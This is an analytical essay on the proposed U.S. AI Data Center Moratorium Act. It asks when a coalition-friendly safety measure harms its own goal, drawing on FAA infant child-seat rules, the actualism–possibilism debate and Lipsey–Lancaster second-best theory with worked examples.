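# Sound goals and harmful policies: judging a safety measure chosen to build a coalition

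## The data center moratorium dispute and the question it raises

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would stop construction of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced it on March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24. The Associated Press, in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

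A data center moratorium is a temporary ban on building or permitting new data centers, the large buildings that house computer servers. Most such bans come from towns, counties and states concerned about electricity, water or noise. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have a broader aim for theirs, which *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity." People who fear a catastrophe from AI could now join forces with a much larger public that does not want data centers nearby. In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay published the following week, Anton Leicht urged them not to, because he thought a moratorium would probably set back the safety they care about.

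Advocates in many fields back measures because many groups can unite behind them, even when those measures serve the advocates' goal poorly. When does such a measure harm the goal itself, and what evidence would show that harm?

### What the bill would do

The bill has two tests for an AI data center, and a site needs to meet only one. The first is whether a company uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second is whether the site can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has either liquid cooling or server racks built to take 20 kilowatts or more each. News reports usually give only the 20-megawatt figure as the threshold. Few large new sites would fall outside the bill's definition. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the largest clusters of data centers in the country, puts a typical one at 30 to 200 megawatts, according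 to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026).

The ban would cover upgrades as well as new buildings, and it would stop work already under way. It has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions, including one that expressly ends the moratorium. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity." Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent it from displacing them. Data centers built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities they affected could reject them.

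Of these conditions, the review of products bears most directly on catastrophe, but it applies at release, so it would seem not to cover a system that a company kept for internal use. The bill also orders the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and other topics, none of which concern the models that companies train there.

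A separate section would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to prohibit the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. The conditions are so demanding that it is hard to think of a country that would meet them on the first day. Sanders's office presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

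The summary of the bill changed slightly between March and June. Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things that AI products must not threaten. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability." A safety advocate would have reason to notice the change, although a press release is limited evidence and Ocasio-Cortez's own statement in it still refers to "existential harm."

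A ban on building data centers can slow AI development because companies need them to train and run their models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Those chips need fast links to one another, a great deal of power and constant cooling. Running the finished model for millions of users takes more of the same machines.

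### Who opposes data centers, and why

Environmental groups were the first to push for a national moratorium. In December 2025, more than 230 progressive organizations wrote to Congress asking for one, and Sanders took up the call days later, according to a Mother Jones (2026) story first published by WIRED. Food & Water Watch, the environmental watchdog that organized the letter, advised Sanders's office on the moratorium and helped write a similar bill in New York. In Oregon, public health and farm groups have joined the environmentalists, and about 100 people rallied at the state capitol in September for a three-year pause, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

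Rising electricity bills have drawn criticism of data centers from the political right. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has attacked data centers over them, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill to shield customers from the rate increases. How far the complaint is justified is disputed. *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, dismissed the fears about water and energy as disproven. But the opponents have a case on bills. Cornell University researchers later found in *Nature Energy* that data centers had raised wholesale power prices unevenly, most of all on grids already under strain, and that the burden fell hardest on poorer rural households, according to *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* (CBS News).

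Both supporters and opponents of a moratorium cite jobs. Sanders wants one partly because he expects AI to replace workers. When New York's governor ordered a pause, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union protested that it "kills good-paying union jobs," as WXXI News reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, predicts that a national ban would result in the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

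All of this reflects distrust of technology companies. Sanders speaks of "Big Tech oligarchs." Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, ran a segment on his show about data centers "devouring" public land. Fear of catastrophe also appears in the bill, whose findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The findings also cite a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

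The fullest account of why some safety advocates saw an opening here comes from Leicht, who is their critic, so it needs some caution. He describes a movement encouraged by larger street demonstrations, by a senator who repeated its arguments on the Senate floor, and by sympathy from Hawley on the other side of the aisle. The advocates knew that their allies had other concerns, he writes, but felt that they had found "a tiger they can ride." Local resistance was certainly strong. By one count that Mother Jones cites, it stalled or ended $98 billion worth of projects in a single quarter of 2025.

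### State and local moratoriums up to December 2026

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, for sites above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to one year on July 14 for sites above 50 megawatts. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold. As of November 23, she had not acted on it and had until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek froze data center deals on state land in September, and in October she told regulators to stop issuing air and water permits to data centers until July 2027. The permit freeze was expected to halt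 most development, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Loudoun County voted on November 17 for a pause of 10 months, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, or 12 months, according to Cornfield (2026) in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. In Texas, Denton adopted a 90-day moratorium and Fort Worth is weighing one. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has pledged an executive order on her first day in office, while legislators discuss a pause of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*. In a CBS News exit poll at the November midterms, large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community.

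The word "moratorium" covers very different rules. Thresholds in the state bills that the Rockefeller Institute compared in June ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, and some bills set none. Loudoun's pause is among the looser ones. Developers can still file applications and county staff can still review them, but the supervisors will postpone most final votes, which could affect 33 active applications. Projects can proceed if they are in one large tax district or don't need a vote by the supervisors.

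Even these modest measures have had effects that were probably unintended. Oregon's transportation department paused 20 permit applications for fiber broadband after Kotek's order on state land, as D'Attaray (2026) reported in *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects*. In March Kotek had blocked a data center on state property in Salem, and the developers then submitted plans for private land, just before the city council met to consider its own moratorium. That case involved only one project and a short move. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that New York's pause would send investment elsewhere, but this is a forecast from an interested party.

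Lawsuits are another cost. Two companies are suing Loudoun County for a combined $344 million, according to FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, although the suits concern applications the county denied before the pause.

For someone worried about catastrophe, the conditions for ending these pauses matter more than their length. New York will lift its ban once officials finish standards for data centers, as CBS News reported in *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. Kotek is waiting for an advisory committee and the 2027 legislative session. Loudoun is reviewing where data centers may go and how companies must build them, and Denton is revising its ordinances. None of the four has made the safety of AI models a condition for resuming construction. This fits the worry that a broad coalition will pass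 the popular parts of a pause and drop the rest, but it is weak evidence because these measures were about local harms from the start and never included AI safety terms.

New Mexico offers a closer example of that worry. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium there in July, when colleagues told her it was "dead on arrival." After the idea became popular, legislators who had supported a huge data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI began to support it too, and she now accuses House leaders of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them." Angelica Rubio, a fellow sponsor, hopes the new supporters are sincere. The legislature does not meet until January, so nobody can yet say which of them is right.

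### Leicht's claim and the terms of the dispute

When critics call the federal bill hopeless or badly designed, supporters of a pause reply that a bold proposal changes what politicians are willing to discuss, and better policy can follow. Leicht calls this "a reasonable defense for coalition-building," but denies that it justifies choosing an "actively harmful policy vehicle." His main reason is that a halt in the United States alone would push chips, money and talent abroad. He expects politicians in a hurry to pass the domestic ban and leave the international treaty for later.

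The claim depends on distinguishing three terms. A *goal* is the outcome people want from a policy, such as a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. A *policy vehicle*, or instrument, is the bill, rule or demand they use to pursue it. A *coalition* is a set of groups that support the same vehicle, whether or not they share a goal. Food & Water Watch and a researcher who fears human extinction can belong to the same coalition even though their goals are quite different.

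A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable AI, and most of its advocates want it to be international and verified. Sanders calls his bill a pause, but a construction ban would only approximate one, because companies could keep training models in existing data centers. The bill's findings quote two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as open to a slowdown if other countries joined it. But the moratorium would bind only the United States and rely on the export ban to influence other countries.

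A measure is "harmful" here if its goal would have been better served had nobody pursued the measure. This definition includes the effects of the campaign as well as those of the law. Because the federal bill has so little chance of passing, the campaign's effect on AI politics may matter more than anything the law would do to AI. Whether a measure is harmful also depends on whose goal is being considered. A moratorium that holds down a county's electricity bills has worked for the residents who asked for it. The same moratorium may have raised, lowered, or not changed the risk of catastrophe, and Leicht's charge concerns only that risk.

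## Judging the instrument separately from the goal

Leicht's charge against the moratorium does not depend on doubting its goal. Whether a construction ban would lower the risk of catastrophe from AI is a question about cause and effect, separate from the question of values about whether people should want that risk lowered. Someone could correctly predict that a ban would backfire, meaning that it would work against its own goal, whether or not they share the fears behind it. An advocate who responds to the charge by explaining how serious the danger is has therefore not yet answered it.

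A small question of aviation safety shows this more clearly than AI politics does, because researchers have quantified it. In AI politics, people dispute almost every causal claim.

### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap, but anyone older must have a seat and a belt. In a crash, no adult is strong enough to hold on to even a small child. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has long wanted a rule requiring a child seat for every infant. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Association of Flight Attendants have also pressed for one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, agrees that an infant is safer in a child seat.

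But a child seat takes up a passenger seat, which usually means another ticket. Some parents who now fly with a baby for free would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated how these effects compare. Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year. Passengers of all ages died at a rate of 27.7 per 100 million boardings, and about 30 percent of those deaths came in crashes that somebody survived, where a child seat might help. The authors assumed that in such a crash an infant on a lap runs 1.25 times the average passenger's risk of death, and an infant in a child seat half the average risk. The deaths prevented each year are then

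6.5 million × (27.7 ÷ 100 million) × 0.30 × (1.25 − 0.50) ≈ 0.4

or about two every five years. With the least and most favorable assumptions about the seats, the answer ranged from 0.05 to 1.6.

The authors assumed that each flight a family gave up would add about 300 miles of driving. Parents with small children drive more safely than most people, so the authors set their risk per mile at 0.3 of the national average. Even so, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5.4 percent of families switched to cars. This break-even share depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 13 percent if the average flight replaces 200 miles of driving, and drops to about 1 percent if the families drive no more safely than everybody else. The authors settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent for the break-even share and thought it unlikely to exceed 15 percent.

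They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving. The FAA had estimated about 20 percent in 1995. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) used 14 percent, on the reasoning that the rule would raise the price of an average family's trip by 45 percent. It predicted that the rule would cause 72 additional deaths over ten years, compared with one it might prevent. Flying had become so safe by then that no infant had died for lack of a child seat since 1994. On these figures, the rule would avoid a net loss of life only if no more than about one family in 500 drove instead.

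The FAA asked for public comment in 1998 on requiring child restraints, and it dropped the idea in August 2005. *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) explains that the agency expected a requirement to cause a net increase in deaths and injuries because families would choose to drive. Most of the roughly 150 comments supported a requirement, but many came from private citizens who did not address the technical questions. No one submitted data that convinced the agency that the harm from extra driving would not outweigh the benefit. The FAA still strongly recommends that parents use the seats, and in a later update it distinguished that goal from the requirement: "The virtues of using proper child restraint systems are not at issue."

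The main dissent is the NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), which objects that nobody had measured how many families switch to driving. It looks instead at road deaths when air travel fell after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Passenger boardings dropped 8.3 percent between 2000 and 2002, yet deaths of children under five in road vehicles fell from 539 to 472. The objection about measurement is fair, because the FAA's 14 percent is an assumption about how parents respond to prices. The argument from road deaths is much weaker. The FAA's 72 deaths come to about seven a year among people of all ages, too few to detect in national road statistics, and the NTSB analysis itself attributes much of the decline to child seats in cars.

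Around the time of the 2005 decision, government studies estimated 13 to 42 added road deaths over a decade, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Even the lowest estimate is higher than the number of infants the seats might save on aircraft in the same period, which is four or five, so the rule would probably have caused more deaths than it prevented, although nobody can say how many more.

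### Three verdicts and what each needs

Suppose that 14 percent of families would switch to driving. The rule is then *harmful*, because more people would die than if nobody had pursued it. This verdict compares the rule with what would have happened under no measure at all, which differs from the situation beforehand. Road deaths of small children were already falling in 2000 to 2002, so if the FAA had imposed a harmful rule in those years, a before-and-after comparison could have made it look like a success.

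If 2 percent of families switched, the rule would be *flawed but beneficial on balance*. Some people who would have arrived safely by air would die in cars, and the rule's supporters would have to admit it, but the seats would save more lives than that, compared, as before, with having no rule. A critic therefore can't establish harm just by pointing to a way a measure backfires, or even to its victims. The critic also has to show that the damage exceeds the benefit, which requires a rough idea of the size of each.

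A measure is *inferior* if it is better than nothing but worse than something else its supporters could have pursued with the same effort. A critic who calls a measure inferior must therefore name the alternative. For child seats, airlines could let parents reserve the neighboring seat for a baby at no charge whenever the flight has room. Parents would pay nothing extra, so they would have no reason to drive instead. According to Newman and colleagues, the FAA modeled this option and found it far superior to a requirement. The alternative must also be achievable, which rules out a perfect law that no legislature would pass. Free neighboring seats have become less available as flights have filled up. Major American airlines filled about 73 percent of their seats in 2003, and the figure across the system was 83 percent by 2011.

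If a campaign for a moratorium only takes up time that its supporters might have spent on something more useful, it is clearer to call it inferior than harmful. A harmful campaign leaves the goal worse off than if its supporters had done nothing. Leicht's phrase "actively harmful" commits him to this stronger claim. Evidence that safety advocates could achieve more by other means would be a good reason for them to change course, but it would not show that he is right.

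### Internal and external criticism

Newman and colleagues also calculated that if the extra seat cost $200 per round trip, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each death it prevented, even if no family switched to driving. A parent campaigning for child seats could accept that figure and keep campaigning, believing that a child's life is worth any price, but could not dismiss the road deaths, because the campaign's purpose is to save children's lives.

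The argument about road deaths is an internal criticism, meaning one based on the goal of the measure's supporters. The argument about money is external because it is based on a different concern. External criticism can be sound, and a government has to consider it, but it rarely persuades committed advocates and cannot show that they are defeating their own purpose. Most complaints about data center moratoriums, such as lost construction jobs, lost investment and lawsuits against counties, are external for someone who fears a catastrophe. Leicht's claim that a domestic halt would push chips and talent abroad is internal.

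A cost can move from one category to the other if it uses up something needed to achieve the goal. Even at $20 per round trip, the rule would cost more than 33,000 times as much per year of life saved as requiring seat belts and child restraints in cars. If the money would otherwise have gone to other protection for children, this expense makes the rule inferior by the advocates' own standard, but if it would have gone on holidays, the criticism remains external to their goal.

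Much also depends on how the advocates would state their goal. The break-even share of 5.4 percent is based on deaths of everyone in the car and some people outside it. The FAA blurred this in 2005 when it reported the result as one about children under two. An advocate who cared only about infants could reply that most of the additional dead would be adults, and that the break-even share for infants alone would be a good deal higher. The NTSB staff used another standard, arguing that leaving infants unprotected is no more acceptable than exempting passengers over 80 from wearing a belt. For someone whose goal is equal protection aboard the aircraft, highway deaths, however terrible, are a harm outside that goal.

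Advocates can claim success for almost any measure by narrowing its goal after the fact. A critic should hold them to the goal they gave when they asked for support. Few parents who wrote to the FAA can have wanted fewer infants to die in aircraft even if more people died overall. The problem is worse in a coalition, because its members really do have different goals.

### The law and the campaign for it

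The FAA never adopted the child seat rule, so nobody died on the road because of it. But the campaign for the rule had gone on for at least two decades by 2005, and some useful things happened during that time. In February 1997 a White House commission recommended that the FAA require the seats, and in July most major American airlines began to offer a 50 percent discount for infants who flew in their own seats. When the FAA gave up on a requirement in 2005, it also made it easier for airlines to use child seats designed for aircraft and expanded its effort to inform parents.

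It is uncertain whether pressure for a requirement produced any of this. The FAA did not claim that it had, and an airline might offer a discount for commercial reasons. But the timing makes a connection plausible, and nobody is worse off for taking an optional discount. If the connection is real, campaigning for the requirement made infants safer, even though the requirement itself would have led to more deaths.

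Conversely, advocates can damage their cause while pursuing an excellent law, for example by tying it to one political party or by making claims that later prove false. The effects of enacting a measure and of campaigning for it need separate assessments because one may be good while the other is bad, and a full expected-value calculation has to include both. When a bill is as unlikely to pass as the federal moratorium, an argument that the law would be a disaster is of little use in deciding whether to hold a rally for it.

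Campaigns can also end in a law that nobody asked for. Advocates propose a package, and their allies pass a *partial version* that keeps the easy parts and drops the hard ones. If the whole package would serve the goal well but the partial version would harm it, advocates who foresee the partial version passing have to decide whether to campaign at all.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued about this kind of decision for decades. Holly Smith published the original example in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Jackson and Pargetter used a version of it in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) to defend one of the two main answers.

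A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that she will soon present at a job interview. If he agrees and writes the comments, she will get a first-rate job. If he declines, she will ask somebody else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If he agrees but writes nothing, she will get no job. Procrastinate is capable of writing the comments, but if he agrees, he will put it off and never do it. Should he agree?

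*Actualism* is the view that what a person ought to do depends on what would actually happen after each choice. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline, because if he agreed, he wouldn't write the comments and the student would end up with nothing. *Possibilism* is the view that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him. Procrastinate's best course is to agree and write the comments, so a possibilist would say he ought to agree. Both sides accept that he could write the comments but wouldn't, and they disagree about which of these facts determines his duty.

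Possibilists face the objection that their advice can lead to the worst outcome. If Professor Procrastinate said yes, as they think he should, but then didn't write, the student would lose both jobs. A friend who knew his habits would surely tell him to say no. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to agree and write, and a conditional duty to decline, given that he is not going to write. Some add that the friend should tell him to decline, because that is the best the friend can do for the student, even though the advice is strictly speaking false.

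Critics object that actualism lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help merely because he is the sort of person who doesn't help. A more alarming case is a murderer who, because of his character, will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. An actualist has to say that he ought to kill the one, even though he could choose to kill nobody.

Jackson and Pargetter tried to soften this. In their version of actualism, what someone ought to do depends on which options are being compared. Procrastinate ought to decline when the choice is between agreeing and declining, but he ought to agree and then write when the choice is among complete courses of action. He cannot do both, which seems a fatal flaw in a theory of what people ought to do. They reply that he can meet all his obligations, because if he did agree and write, it would no longer be true that he would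 fail to write, and the duty to decline would disappear. But they must then deny a principle most people find obvious, that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. A practical person would also still wonder which of the two obligations to act on.

### Allies who stop halfway

In the moratorium dispute, agreeing to comment corresponds to joining the coalition, and writing the comments corresponds to securing the international treaty that would keep AI development from moving abroad. If Leicht is right that politicians would stop at the domestic ban and that the ban alone would do harm, an actualist would tell safety advocates not to join. A possibilist might seem to support joining, because a ban followed by a treaty is the best course available.

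Procrastinate can write the comments himself, but an advocate cannot ratify a treaty. Schmidtz (2016), in *Ideal Theory for a Political World*, argues that the example loses its force when the expected failure is somebody else's. He compares two chess players. One cannot bring himself to move a pawn, which has no bearing on whether the move is good. The other could easily make the move, but it would be a bad one because his opponent would then checkmate him in three turns. Other people's choices are part of the situation an advocate faces. Possibilism requires people to take the best action available to them, so it does not support a plan that works only if the Senate does something it will not do.

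That removes most of the disagreement between the two theories in this case. Some remains because advocates control their own later conduct. They could join the coalition and then publicly withdraw their support if the treaty disappeared from the bill. If they expect that they would not do so, out of loyalty, fatigue or pleasure at winning something, they are in Procrastinate's position. An actualist would tell them to take this weakness into account before they join.

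Critics of actualism may still feel that staying out excuses the allies. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonizing. Both doctors intend to play golf, whatever the other does. Slice clearly should not operate, because nobody will close the wound, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Neither doctor has failed in a duty of his own, yet something has gone badly wrong. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to what people do together without applying to any of them alone. Each doctor acquires a duty only if the other does his part.

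Advocates who stay out of a coalition because they expect it to abandon the treaty are in a position much like Slice's. They can refuse to start something that will do harm if left unfinished, and still maintain that the country ought to have both the ban and the treaty. But the example is also uncomfortable for them, because each doctor can excuse himself by pointing to the other's game of golf. Similarly, politicians may neglect a treaty because no movement demands one, while the movement holds back because it expects them to neglect it. Just as Slice would be sensible to telephone Patch before deciding, advocates would be sensible to find out whether their allies would commit to the treaty, and whether pressure could change their minds, before treating the forecast as fixed.

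Philosophers usually tell these stories as though everyone knew what would happen, but political outcomes are uncertain. The new supporters of a moratorium in New Mexico, for example, may or may not weaken it. If advocates expect that their allies will probably stop halfway, they have a reason to hesitate. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the allies are to stop and how much damage would follow. Advocates would want a figure like the break-even share in the child seat calculation, but none exists for a political coalition.

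The examples also assume that a half-finished job is worse than none. A broken promise leaves the student worse off than a refusal would, and an open wound leaves the patient worse off than no operation. Economists have a formal theory of how half a good plan can do harm, called the theory of the second best, but many half-finished plans do some good. If a domestic ban without a treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe even slightly, then even the certainty that allies would stop there would be no reason to call the ban harmful.

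## What the theory of the second best proves

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a proof that when an ideal has several requirements and one of them will go unmet, meeting all the others is generally not the best thing to do. This result, the theory of the second best, has become a standard warning against half-finished reforms, but it proves less than many people who cite it assume.

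### A monopoly that pollutes

Suppose one company sells all the cement in a region. Demand is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, so buyers value the first unit at nearly 10 and each later unit a little less. Each unit costs the company 2 to make and causes untaxed pollution that costs the neighbors 4, so the full cost of a unit is 6.

The company's profit is (10 − Q − 2) × Q, which is highest when it makes 4 units and sells them at 6. The net gain to society is what the units are worth to their buyers, minus the full cost of making them:

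W = (10Q − Q²/2) − 6Q = 4Q − Q²/2

At 4 units the gain is 8, and no other quantity would give more.

If a regulator breaks up the monopoly, competition pushes the price down to 2 and buyers take 8 units. The net gain falls to 0 because buyers value each of the last four units at less than 6, and the losses on those units cancel the gains on the first four. Taxing the pollution while leaving the monopoly in place is a smaller mistake. A tax of 4 leads the company to cut output to 2 units, which reduces the net gain to 6. Doing both would return the net gain to its original level of 8, but the 16 that the company used to make in profit would go to the treasury.

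A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, while competing firms that pay nothing for their pollution sell too much. With these numbers the two defects cancel exactly, so removing only one makes things worse.

### The theorem in words and symbols

Economists had found effects like this in work on tariffs and taxes. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey recalls reading an article on customs unions and realizing that economists kept discovering the same result without recognizing how general it was. Lancaster found a proof that afternoon.

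The proof covers any problem of getting the most out of limited means. Let x₁, …, xₙ be quantities that somebody can choose, such as the amounts of n goods that an economy produces. A function F(x₁, …, xₙ) measures how good the result is, and an equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes what is possible, since more of one good means less of another. Write Fᵢ for the value of a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for what it costs in resources. At the best point,

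Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1.

The left side is the rate at which people could trade good i for good n and be no worse off. The right side is the rate at which the economy can make one in place of the other. If the rates differed, some switch between the two goods would improve the result. These equations follow from the problem's first-order conditions. Economists call them Paretian conditions, after Vilfredo Pareto, who considered an outcome efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

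*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) gives an example with fruit. Apples and bananas sell at cost, which is $3 a pound for apples and $1 a pound for bananas. Coconuts cost $1.50 each to produce, but a monopolist sells them for $3. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut and a pound of apples as equally valuable, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. As a result, it produces too few coconuts. If nobody can remove the monopoly, should apples and bananas still sell at cost?

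To answer this, Lipsey and Lancaster supposed that something blocks the first condition, so that

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, with k different from 1.

The best available outcome now has to satisfy this equation as well as G = 0. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, goes through the derivation, which gives new conditions that can be written as

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ + mHᵢ) / (Gₙ + mHₙ).

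Here Hᵢ is how much a little more of good i shifts the blocked equation, and m is a number that is zero only if the blockage does no harm. The old condition for good i still holds only if the terms containing m happen to cancel, and in general they don't.

The fruit example shows why. Suppose apples and bananas sell at cost. A small shift in production from one to the other then does almost no damage, just as a step near the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. But the shift may also affect how many coconuts people want, and because the coconut market is far from its best point, a small push in the right direction there brings a real gain. If shoppers buy apples as a substitute for coconuts, a modest tax on apples would lead some of them to buy coconuts instead and leave people better off on the whole.

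Once one of the Paretian conditions is out of reach, Lipsey and Lancaster concluded, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable." In one of their examples, a small country makes one good and imports two others, and it has a duty on one of the imports that it cannot remove. Under ideal free trade, neither import would bear a duty. But given the fixed duty, the best duty on the other import depends on how people use it:

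- If they use it together with the domestic good, its duty should be higher than the fixed one.
- If it is a substitute for both of the other goods, its duty should be above zero but lower than the fixed one.
- If they use it together with the other import, the government should subsidize it.

In none of these cases is the free-trade answer of no duty the best one.

The theorem has an exception when the parts of the problem are separable, meaning roughly that changes in one part do not affect the trade-offs in another. The old conditions then remain right. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few real economies, if any, where anyone has shown separability to hold. Lipsey and Lancaster also stated their result in a stronger form, that one can reach the second best only by departing from all the other conditions. Wiens points out that this goes beyond their proof, which shows only that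 meeting the other conditions is not necessarily best.

### Why partial reform can still work

The theorem compares meeting the remaining conditions with the best outcome still available, so it can show that a partial reform is inferior to that outcome, but not that it is harmful. Lipsey and Lancaster addressed harm only in a corollary, which states that theory alone cannot determine whether meeting more of the conditions will improve on the present situation while one stays unmet.

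The theorem also does not imply that partial reforms usually fail. In the cement example, suppose that the pollution from each unit costs the neighbors 1 instead of 4. The monopoly then yields a net gain of 20, competition without a pollution tax yields 24, and the best possible policy yields 24.5. Breaking up the monopoly and ignoring the pollution would achieve nearly all of the possible improvement. This reform helps if pollution costs less than 2 per unit and does harm if it costs more. Someone who knows only that the market has two defects cannot tell whether the reform would help. As in the case of the families who might drive instead of fly, somebody has to measure the size of the effects.

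When one defect is permanent, the best policy may also be a weaker version of the usual remedy for another. If the pollution costs 6 per unit and the monopoly is permanent, the best tax is 4. A tax of 6 would be right in a competitive market, but here it would cut output too far because the monopolist already restricts output.

Lipsey never took the theorem as a reason to leave things alone. He thinks nobody can calculate the second-best policy for a whole economy, because real markets depart from the ideal in too many ways at once, through monopoly, poor information, pollution, regulation and the unpredictable course of new technology. Because he thinks the effect of any one change depends on its context, he recommends piecemeal improvements, each judged separately with a mixture of theory, evidence and "large doses of judgment." He also complains that economics graduates, when asked about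 a taxed market, tend to recommend removing the tax without considering its effects elsewhere. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), he disputes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that, when neither the ideal nor the second best is achievable, following the ideal rules one at a time is the best policy under quite general conditions.

### Whether the ideal is still a guide

Political philosophers have used the theorem to argue against describing a perfectly just society and treating it as a target for reform. They usually say that such descriptions rest on unrealistic assumptions. John Rawls, for example, assumed that citizens have a sense of justice and that their society is closed to the outside world. These philosophers argue that because the assumptions are false, the theorem implies that his principles are not necessarily the right ones for real societies to follow.

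Wiens shows that this is a misreading. The conditions in the theorem are the results of working out an ideal, such as the equations above or Rawls's principles of justice, not the assumptions that went into it. The polluting monopoly shows the difference. Economists usually derive efficient markets from the assumptions that firms compete and that nobody suffers from pollution without compensation. Both assumptions fail in the cement market, yet the result they are supposed to deliver still holds, because the price and the full cost of the last unit are both 6. Strictly speaking, then, the example is not an instance of the theorem, though it makes the same practical point about removing one defect at a time.

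So the theorem doesn't rule out ideals as targets unless there is good reason to think that one of their principles will remain unmet. Wiens doubts that anyone can show this for ideals in general. But he thinks the theorem defeats the common fallback claim that even an unreachable ideal is worth approaching as closely as possible. Someone who wants to defend a particular ideal as a target has to either give causal evidence that people will probably reach it, or work out where the attempt would probably end and compare that outcome with the alternatives. Wiens adds that the ideal is no longer needed after such a comparison, because the best feasible option is worth choosing whether or not it resembles an ideal.

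An advocate of a pause in AI development faces the same two tasks. If the ideal is a domestic halt together with an international treaty, the advocate needs evidence that the treaty will follow, or an argument that the halt alone would be better than the other options, because being part of the ideal isn't enough to justify the halt.

In his later paper, Wiens narrows the warning further. He imagines someone who judges societies by their freedom, equality and security, where more of one means less of another. The theorem applies if something distorts the balance between two of these values. If one value, such as equality, is only capped, the ideal balance between the other two survives, and the best response is to make up the shortfall elsewhere, as most people would expect. This distinction is correct, but his numerical example of the distorted balance does not work as he describes. Equality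 and security enter his equations only as a product, so the two balances he treats as separate are a single equation, and disturbing one disturbs the other. The general proof does not depend on the example.

A more basic objection appears in a blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, which argues that the theorem has little to do with whether people should stay close to an ideal. It is about the ratios between quantities, and in the best achievable state some of the quantities themselves may still be at their ideal levels. The theorem also requires the value of one quantity to depend on the amounts of the others, which suggests that the quantities are not the basic things that people care about. If basic goods are valuable independently of one another, the total value is a sum,

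V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ),

and if more of each good is always better, there is a sense in which the best achievable state is also the one closest to the ideal.

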